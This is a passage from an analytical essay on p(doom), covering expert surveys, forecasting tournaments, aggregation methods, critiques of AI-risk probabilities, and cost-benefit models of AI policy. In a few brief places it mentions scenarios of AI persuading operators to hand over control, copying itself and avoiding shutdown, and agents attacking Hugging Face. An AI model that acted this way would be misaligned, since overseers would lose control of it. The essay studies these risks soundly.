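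The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, adds that a quarter of them gave 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

The median doubled in 14 months, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The two rounds also surveyed different sets of authors. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but these figures don't show that the typical researcher became twice as worried.

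The respondents, whose median estimate was 10%, also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Many were also more concerned about other harms. For the next 30 years, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

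The survey also shows how much a definition can change a forecast. Researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When they were asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. The two questions are so similar that AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. These effects carry over into calculations like Carlsmith's. Someone who used these dates to judge his premise 1 would put it well above 50% with the first question and below 50% with the second.

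Different groups give very different answers to nearly the same question. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% range. The organisers had changed the wording slightly, and people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

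*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times each. The 10% figure matches the human median, and more expensive models tended to give higher numbers. This is poor evidence that 10% is correct, because language models learn from what people write, and people have written a great deal about p(doom).

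### Making forecasters argue

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see what would happen if forecasters had to defend their answers, which surveys don't require. The institute recruited 80 experts, some on AI and others on threats such as nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on mostly short-range questions. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams, where they explained their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. The institute offered prizes for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

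At the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of argument had done little to narrow the gap.

These numbers are much lower than those from AI Impacts, but the questions differ. AI Impacts asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline in its general question, while the tournament's question covered only extinction by 2100. The tournament also had a question about AI killing at least a tenth of humanity. The median answer was 12% among the AI experts and 2.13% among the superforecasters, so both groups thought most AI disasters on that scale would leave survivors.

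In late spring 2026, the institute used the one-tenth threshold again in a survey of experts, experienced forecasters and the public. Bloomberg, as relayed by Insider.gr, called the institute's polling the best effort it knew of. Bloomberg's own answer to whether AI will kill us all was "probably not", though it considered the odds still worryingly high. The institute also checks its forecasters' accuracy over time, but nobody can check a forecast about 2100 until the century is nearly over.

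Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's newer forecasts depend on stated conditions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* looks at democracy in the world's ten largest economies, two of which, China and Russia, are authoritarian. The typical expert and superforecaster expected that number to be about the same in 2040. But experts saw a roughly 25% chance that two more of those countries would become authoritarian if AI progress is rapid. An unconditional forecast would not have shown what experts thought rapid progress could do.

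### Turning many forecasts into one

Suppose three people put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 5% and 50%. A journalist who wants a single figure has at least three ways to get one:

- **Mean.** Add the forecasts and divide by three: (0.1 + 5 + 50)/3 ≈ 18.4%.
- **Median.** Take the middle forecast, which is 5%.
- **Geometric mean of odds.** Convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). This gives about 0.001, 0.053 and 1. Multiply them, take the cube root, and get odds of about 0.037, which is a probability of 3.6%.

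The mean is five times the result of the geometric method, although both use the same three opinions. If the most worried person goes from 50% to 90%, the mean rises to 31.7% and the geometric result to 7.2%. If the least worried person goes from 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric result falls to 0.8%. The median stays at 5% in both cases.

The best choice depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of the three has the right theory of AI and nobody can tell which, each theory should get a third of the weight and the mean is correct. If all three share roughly the same theory but made random errors, the geometric method makes more sense, because an estimate ten times too high can cancel one ten times too low. The median is useful when a few people may have answered carelessly, but it ignores how extreme the other answers are.

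The geometric method fails if anyone claims to be certain. Andreessen's zero would make the combined figure zero even if a thousand other people said 50%. Arithmetic means avoid that problem but give a small, very worried minority a lot of influence. Depending on the method, a newspaper could truthfully report the latest AI Impacts survey as either "researchers see a 10% risk" or "researchers see an 18% risk", and many readers would assume that the second headline described a more worried group of researchers.

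### Why the forecasts differ

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a study, published in 2024, to find out why the two sides disagreed. For eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read each other's arguments and talked. Neither group changed its estimate much. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

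Both sides could explain the opposing view, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, but the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap.

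The two groups agreed more about the distant future. When the institute asked about very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and a collapse in population or wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics expected AI to take longer to become powerful and people to have time to respond. If the sceptics are right, almost everyone will see p(doom) as high over Cappelen and colleagues' long horizon.

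Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other as an agent that people may not be able to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, which is central to the case for alarm. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas.

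Field's result could mean that sceptics would worry more if they knew the arguments. It could also arise because people who already find AI frightening are more likely to read about it. The sceptics in the institute's study spent eight weeks on the arguments and barely changed their minds, which suggests that unfamiliarity explains only part of the disagreement.

*Why They Disagree*, a paper from December 2025, uses language models to sort each argument about AI risk on a popular podcast into definitions, facts, claims about cause and effect, and moral values. On existential risk, the speakers differed little in their moral values and disagreed mainly about cause and effect. Some thought engineers could design complex systems to behave as intended, while others expected such systems to develop behaviour that nobody had planned.

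Podcast guests are a narrow sample, and values can make a large difference to the estimates of people outside it. Carlsmith gave 95% to premise 6, which is largely a judgement about what makes the future good. An effective accelerationist who would be happy for conscious machines to replace us might accept all his other probabilities but give that premise 10%. Her p(doom) would then be about 0.5%, even though she and Carlsmith thought humanity was equally likely to lose power.

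## Whether these probabilities can be trusted

After eight weeks of argument, the median p(doom) was still 0.12% among the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and 20% among its worried forecasters. A government that wants to act on a p(doom) therefore has to decide whose estimate to use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use any of these estimates.

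Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities for one-off events. They don't mind researchers or companies forecasting extinction, and object only to governments relying on the results. A minister who restricts people because of a forecast must be able to explain it to them, while someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them to anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by counting similar past cases, by reasoning from a reliable theory, or by pointing to her record of good judgement. They argue that none of these works for AI extinction.

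### No past cases to count

A forecaster's reference class is the set of past cases she counts. An insurer might count accidents among all drivers in a city, or only among drivers of the same age with the same type of car. That choice might change the estimate by 20%, a difference insurers can tolerate.

Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, gives the example of Greece possibly leaving the euro in 2015. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they think human extinction caused by AI is far less like past events than a Greek exit was. Forecasters have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents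 that killed many people, but none of these cases shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

In Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, one person counts about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, finds that none killed humanity, and puts the danger near 0%. Another counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, from australopithecines onwards, and puts it near 100%. The second count is doubtful, because some of the older species may have evolved into the newer ones instead of being killed off by them. But more careful counting would not settle the argument, since the two people disagree about what to count. LessWrong users call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis".

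Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that governments face other grave risks without a good reference class. Hickman cites the nuclear-policy analyst James Acton, who compares forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to forecasting an American election with only the results from before 1804. Acton still thinks people should try, because trying makes them ask what would raise the risk, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea.

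Hickman's best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus opened a question about it on 11 December 2021. Its forecasters put the chance at 34% within days, 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still printing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. A crowd of forecasters can do better than commentators on an event with few close precedents. But these forecasters could watch troops gather at a border, and they learned the outcome within 11 weeks. People who forecast AI extinction disagree about what the warning signs would be.

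### No tested theory

A forecaster can estimate a probability without past cases if she has a reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often very large asteroids hit. They use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Combining the two estimates gives a probability of catastrophe.

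Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as many computations as a human brain, and then estimate how many a brain performs. Both the assumption and the estimate are much weaker than the steps in the asteroid calculation. Even if both were right, they would only help predict when such AI could exist, and a forecaster would still have to guess whether people would lose control of it.

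One reader of the essay added that AI risk lacks the natural baseline that asteroid risk has, which is the chance of an impact if people do nothing. There would be no AI if people did nothing, and companies try to make AI controllable anyway because customers want products that work.

Hickman doubts that any of this should decide a government's priorities. She thinks that when a government has to divide its attention between asteroids, climate change and AI, a solid case that one danger is tiny is less useful than many speculative arguments about a larger one. She is right that a small risk doesn't deserve more money just because scientists can measure it well. But she assumes that the risk from AI is larger, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can show how large it is.

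### Judgement without a track record

The remaining basis for these probabilities is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found few quantitative models behind them. Some forecasters thought AI might persuade the people who run critical systems to hand over control. Others thought it might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. More optimistic forecasters suggested it might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone.

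Narayanan and Kapoor think skill at ordinary forecasts is little reason to trust someone's forecast of AI extinction. We often trust people who can't fully explain their judgements if they have been right before, but few people would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

They add that a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still have an excellent record. Their example uses two common ways to score forecasts. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability she gave an event and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

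Suppose two forecasters, F and G, each predict a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know these probabilities. F always reports them, but G never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor say each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before there was a 95% chance that F had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

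A footnote gives their reasoning. G's minimum, ε, is 0.01 here. The two forecasters differ only on the fraction ε of events whose true probability is below that minimum. On those events, F's average advantage is proportional to ε with the logarithmic score and to ε² with the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it is proportional to ε² with the logarithmic score and ε³ with the Brier score. The effect of luck on an average of N scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For F's advantage to stand out from luck, N has to be around 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, with the logarithmic score, and around 1/ε⁶, or 10¹², with the Brier score.

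This gives only the order of magnitude, because it leaves out the constants. With the logarithmic score, F's average advantage is about ε²/4, and a single score has a variance of 1/4. A 95% chance that F comes out ahead requires an advantage of 1.645 standard deviations, so:

N ≈ 1.645² × (1/4 + 1/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 2 billion

The number is far smaller if F and G predict the same events, as forecasters in a tournament do. They then get identical scores on every event whose true probability is at least 1%, so most of the luck cancels out when their scores are compared.

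| Scoring rule | Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | Different events (author's calculation) | Same events (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 100 million | about 2 billion | about 100,000 |
| Brier | about 1 trillion | about 2 trillion | about 80,000 |

The 2022 tournament had only 172 questions, far short of even the smaller numbers. But a test could use only rare events. Suppose G gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance was one in a million. If her 1% were right, the chance that none of them would happen would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if none happened, we would have good reason to think she was exaggerating.

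Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call this kind of overestimation "empirically undetectable", because a few hundred similar rare events could reveal it. But nobody can assemble that many events similar to an AI takeover, so their argument about scoring depends on their argument about reference classes.

### How the tournament's forecasters have done so far

Hickman thinks track records can still help. She argues that if someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, we should trust them less when they call AI hype. The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked some track records in its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

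Both groups underestimated AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
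| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Faster progress in language models explains all four failures, so they are not independent. Forecasters sometimes overestimate technology too. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was, and they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did.

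In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who trusted these estimates at all should prefer those of the forecasting experts, who had beaten subject experts in earlier research. In the 2025 check, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters did worse on AI. This is a reason to give less weight to their low estimate of extinction risk, at least where it depends on how capable AI will become. It is a much weaker reason to doubt their views on whether people can keep control of AI, because someone can misjudge how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right that engineers will be able to switch it off.

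The institute found correlations close to zero between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risks such as extinction, and none was statistically significant. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a government can't use past scores to decide whom to believe. It also doesn't support the view that high estimates come from generally poor judgement, because worried people did not score noticeably worse. But the test had only 38 questions, many of them about subjects such as carbon capture, so it could easily have missed a real connection.

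The forecasters easily beat educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Neither algorithm would be much use for estimating p(doom), because extinction has no trend to extend and a prediction of no change would be right every year until extinction happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to use forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or effects on jobs. The 2025 results show that forecasters find those hard too, but when they are wrong, they find out within a few years. The milestones also need careful definitions. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and a machine could pass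 those without being able to do most people's jobs.

### Whether the estimates run too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because of who makes them. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and that belief makes it easy to imagine the change ending badly. In AI safety circles, a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Forecasting also attracts people from the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about extinction.

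Selection may well raise the average, but it is only partly consistent with the tournament's results. The superforecasters gave much lower figures than the AI experts. People who build AI also have financial reasons to play down its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some pressures could push estimates down, but they decline to discuss them because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof.

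Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the scoring rules. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which later forecasts can't offset. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. A second footnote gives the more accurate answer, that she does best by reporting the mean.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is about 3.4%. The mean is her overall probability that the event will happen, so she isn't exaggerating if she reports it, even though she thinks the true figure is probably no higher than 0.1%. But reporting only the mean leaves out how uneven her range is. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that means mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution.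 Bates's best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is 1.6%.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. Researchers had tested it on forecasts about Covid-19 policies, where it worked as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that when evidence is scarce, future forecasters will start from the medians the institute has published. Estimates would then move closer together without anyone having learned more about AI. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander accepts that such incentives have limits, and argues that at some point we have to trust capable people to answer honestly.

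Some researchers are looking for evidence that would change forecasters' minds. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked experts to map out nearer-term events whose outcomes would be most informative about AI risk.

### Doubt about low estimates as well as high ones

Aryeh Englander, who studies AI risk, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that uncertainty also weakens their own position. They argue that nobody can estimate the risk reliably, but they also claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. If the evidence is too poor to support a p(doom) of 20%, it is hard to see how it supports their claim about restrictions, which they put off defending until a later essay. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. Englander thinks governments should also check that their policies would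 help if the risk is high.

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that we should "take the plunge" with AI, because nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do and every particular future for AI is a distant possibility. Alexander calls this inference from uncertainty to safety the safe uncertainty fallacy. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien ship approaching Earth, we would have no idea what it would do, but that would be a poor reason to relax. We also couldn't list a hundred things the aliens might do and conclude that the chance of their killing us was 1%, because the hundred possibilities would not be equally likely.

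Alexander goes wrong in the other direction when he says that someone with no information about a claim should give it 50%. But her p(doom) then depends on which claims she gives 50%. It is 50% if she starts with doom itself, but far lower if she gives 50% to each of Carlsmith's premises or to each of Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even with the survival stories, ignorance should lead to a higher p(doom) than people might first suggest, because the stories are connected. For example, a race between countries that prevented a ban would probably also rush the work on alignment. Alexander admits that nobody is completely ignorant about AI.

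Low estimates can still be reasonable. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues against the assumption that a vastly larger, unprecedented disaster must have at least a 1% or 5% chance because smaller ones have happened. For example, floods kill people every year, but that doesn't mean there is a 1% chance of a flood that drowns everyone.

A very low estimate needs a very reliable argument. Suppose someone puts p(doom) at one in a million but admits a 1% chance that her argument is flawed. If it is flawed, she would put p(doom) at 5%. Her overall estimate should then be about 0.05%, which is about 500 times her original figure. The same correction would lower Yampolskiy's estimate from 99.99% to about 99%.

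### What stating a number adds

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, often argue that governments can't avoid them because every policy implies one. A minister who lets a company release a powerful model for anyone to download is acting as though the chance of disaster is low enough to accept. But her decision puts only a rough upper limit on her estimate of the risk, and that limit depends on how much she thinks a ban would help and what downsides it would have. Two ministers who put the risk at 0.001% and 2% might both allow the release.

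*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* proposes that people decide without probabilities, by suggesting actions, criticising them and choosing the one that best survives the criticism. This works when critics can find a flaw that rules out a proposal however likely catastrophe is. It works less well when the criticism is that a ban sacrifices too much to prevent something so unlikely, because "so unlikely" is already a rough probability.

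Narayanan and Kapoor use rough probabilities too. They say Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, so an optimistic estimate would be around 0.015%. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they decline to quantify probabilities but call their forecast the "median outcome", which is still a claim about probability because it puts half the chances on either side.

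Hickman thinks numbers are clearer than words such as "negligible", which people interpret in very different ways. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* makes a similar point by noting that "very unlikely" describes both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy by then, though the second is much less likely. He adds that a probability doesn't have to show how much the person giving it knows. Someone can give a 50% chance of heads both for a fair coin and for one she suspects is biased in an unknown direction, and we can ask her how she got each figure.

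When people state their probabilities as numbers, we can check whether those numbers are consistent, even if we can't check whether they are correct. Hickman imagines someone who puts p(doom) at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise p(doom) to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated p(doom). Hickman doesn't mention the inconsistency, but it helps her case, because nobody could have found it if the person had only said "negligible" and "more worried".

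### What governments owe the people they restrict

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Consistent numbers would not answer this argument about legitimacy. A ban on downloadable models would hurt most the start-ups and researchers who use them, and a p(doom) based on someone's intuition gives those people no reason to accept it.

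The principle protects other people too. If a company builds a system that might kill its neighbours, the neighbours can reasonably reject the company's belief that the system is safe. A government that allows the work makes them bear a risk based on that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but governments put it on the manufacturer when they license new drugs and aircraft. Choosing between these rules for AI involves rights as well as risk, so a better estimate of p(doom) would not settle the choice.

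Their demand for an explanation is still reasonable, and a government can sometimes meet it without a p(doom). A minister who wanted AI companies to isolate their agents during tests could point to the attack on Hugging Face. Her critics could examine what the agents did and argue about whether the rule would have stopped them, which they could not do with a forecaster's 10% estimate.

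## What a probability changes in a decision

Suppose a minister accepts a p(doom) of 10%, despite the doubts about all such estimates. The figure doesn't tell her whether to inspect data centres, license large models or ban them. For each measure, she needs to know how much it would lower the probability, how bad the catastrophe would be and what the measure would cost. If she goes by expected value, a measure is worth adopting when:

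reduction in probability × loss from the catastrophe > cost of the measure

American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, a figure the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, the deaths of all 340 million or so Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. If inspecting data centres cost $10 billion a year for ten years, or roughly $300 per American in total, the inspections would pay for themselves by lowering the probability of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, or about one chance in 34,000.

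As with Andreessen's argument about delay, p(doom) matters here only because it limits how much risk a measure can remove. Even someone whose p(doom) is 1% should support the inspections if she thinks they would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred. They would then lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, over three times the reduction needed to justify them.

### Three policies and two possible worlds

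The minister may have to choose between whole policies. The numbers in the table below are invented and show how good or bad each result would be, in arbitrary units. In the safe world, AI stays under control no matter how fast companies build it. In the dangerous world, building it fast usually ends in catastrophe.

| Policy | Safe world | Dangerous world |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 10 | −100 |
| Slow down | 7 | −30 |
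| Halt | −25 | −20 |

In the safe world, racing brings cures and growth soonest, slowing down delays some of these benefits, and halting gives up most of them. Halting still has a loss of 20 in the dangerous world because other countries or companies may build the system anyway.

If q is the probability that the world is dangerous, the expected values are:

- Race: 10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q
- Slow down: 7(1 − q) − 30q = 7 − 37q
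- Halt: −25(1 − q) − 20q = −25 + 5q

Racing and slowing down are equally good when 3 = 73q, so q is about 4%. Slowing down and halting are equally good when 32 = 42q, so q is about 76%. Racing is best below 4%, halting is best above 76%, and slowing down is best in between.

| q | Race | Slow down | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **8.9** | 6.6 | −25.0 |
| 10% | −1.0 | **3.3** | −24.5 |
| 50% | −45.0 | **−11.5** | −22.5 |
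| 90% | −89.0 | −26.3 | **−20.5** |

With these payoffs, a person who puts q at 5% should vote for the same bill as a person who puts it at 70%, even though they would sound like opponents in a debate. A person at 3% should vote differently from both, although hardly anyone would notice that this person disagreed with the one at 5%.

The payoffs matter as much as q does, so the minister could change her mind about policy without changing her estimate of the danger. If she learned that slowing down would barely help in the dangerous world, with a payoff of −90 instead of −30, it would be the best policy only when q is between 23% and 31%, and at 10% she should switch to racing. If halting did less harm in the safe world, with a payoff of −5, it would become the best policy at 55% instead of 76%. Someone who refuses to put a number on q could choose the policy with the least bad worst case,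 or the one she would regret least, but she would still need the payoffs.

### How much risk growth can justify

Economists have tried to replace invented payoffs with estimates based on how people value money and life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), Jones asks how long people should keep using a hypothetical AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

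His answer depends on what a year of life is worth. He values it at about $250,000 for the average American, or six times annual consumption of roughly $40,000. Another year of using the AI therefore costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and gains 10%, so people should continue. As they grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop when it reaches ten times their annual consumption.

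How soon that happens depends on their risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Someone with this risk aversion would keep using the AI for 40 years, until consumption was 55 times its starting level, and accept a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. At a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing can never exceed a fixed limit. Someone with this higher risk aversion would stop after four and a half years, when consumption had risen by 57% and the total risk was 4%.

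If the annual risk were 2%, the expected loss from a year of using the AI would equal 12% of consumption, more than the 10% gain, and even the person with log utility should never start. Jones says he made up both the 1% and the 2%. Someone who doesn't know which figure is closer to the true risk can't use this model to decide whether to run the AI for 40 years or not at all.

He uses a second model to calculate the largest one-off chance of extinction worth accepting in return for AI, so he doesn't have to guess the risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and in some versions people live twice as long.

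| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2, infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, because people already have much of the wellbeing that money can buy. Doubling their lifespan raises it by 24 points, because extra years don't lose value the way extra income does and they make up for the years that extinction might take. An accelerationist who wants to persuade cautious people would therefore do better to talk more about medicine and less about growth. Jones also points out that the poor have more to gain from higher consumption than the rich, so they could reasonably accept more risk.

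The second model offers only two choices, using AI or doing without it. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a commentary on the paper, Houlden adds the option of pausing for safety work first. After an August 2025 correction to the commentary's code, the results showed that pausing is best under some assumptions. A person who would accept a 5% risk if she had to decide today might still wait two years to reduce it to 2%.

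### Two models, two very different limits

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether an imaginary planner who cared about everyone's welfare should let AI take over the main decisions. In their model, this raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but might kill everyone at once. At their preferred risk aversion of 1.5, and counting future welfare 3% less for each year of delay, the planner should go ahead only if p(doom) is below 0.28%. The limit is 45% with log utility (a risk aversion of 1) and about 0.001% at a risk aversion of 2.

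That last figure is more than 4,000 times lower than the 4.9% Jones gets at the same risk aversion, although Growiec and Prettner assume much faster growth. Most of the gap comes from how they value life. Jones sets the value to match American estimates. Growiec and Prettner compare today's consumption with the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results fit a ratio of about 47,000 to one. They seem to have measured consumption in dollars and set the minimum at one dollar. At a risk aversion of 1.5, that ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones.

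If Growiec and Prettner's baseline used Jones's value of life and kept everything else the same, the limit would rise from 0.28% to about 16%. A planner who believed the AI researchers' median of 10% would then approve a project they would reject under the published limit, without having learned anything new about AI.

Their case for spending on safety depends less on this choice. They find that even with log utility, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, they would give up about 80%. These sacrifices are less extreme than they sound because consumption in this future grows by 30% a year, so giving up 87.5% would delay each standard of living by about seven years.

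Growiec and Prettner also show why a planner needs to know the chance of a good outcome as well as p(doom). They multiply the chances that transformative AI arrives, takes over, has the wrong goals from the start or goes wrong later. One of their illustrations has a 19% chance of doom and a 6% chance of a lasting boom under friendly AI. Another has a 15% chance of doom and a 65% chance of the boom. Two people with these estimates would seem to nearly agree if they reported only p(doom), but the second has far more reason to build AI.

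### What AI could offer people alive today

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out much of the case for alarm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) argues that even a high risk of catastrophe could be worth taking. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, rather than to playing Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die fairly soon if nothing changes.

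The average living person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

By this test, the launch is worth it if x is below about 97%. The limit is that high largely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If people counted each year of life 3% less for every year they had to wait for it, the limit would be about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years.

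The test also favors launching because it compares launching now with never launching and leaves out the option of waiting. With Bostrom's death rates, launching today at a 20% risk gives the average person 1,120 more years. If five years of safety work would cut the risk to 5%, waiting gives her about 1,180, even allowing for the chance that she dies in the meantime. If the same work takes ten years, waiting gives her about 1,045, so she should prefer to launch now.

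Bostrom compares such delays in a fuller model and finds that the best wait is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety work goes slowly. A long wait is unnecessary if safety work goes very fast, and achieves too little if it goes very slowly. Under many assumptions, he favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

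In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" under present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so a cure for ageing would matter to him soon, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's strongest point, that a permanent ban would deprive living people of an enormous benefit if the cure worked, still holds. But his calculations also support delaying the launch by a few years whenever that would make it much safer, and most people who want to slow AI down are asking for something like that.

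### The weight given to future people

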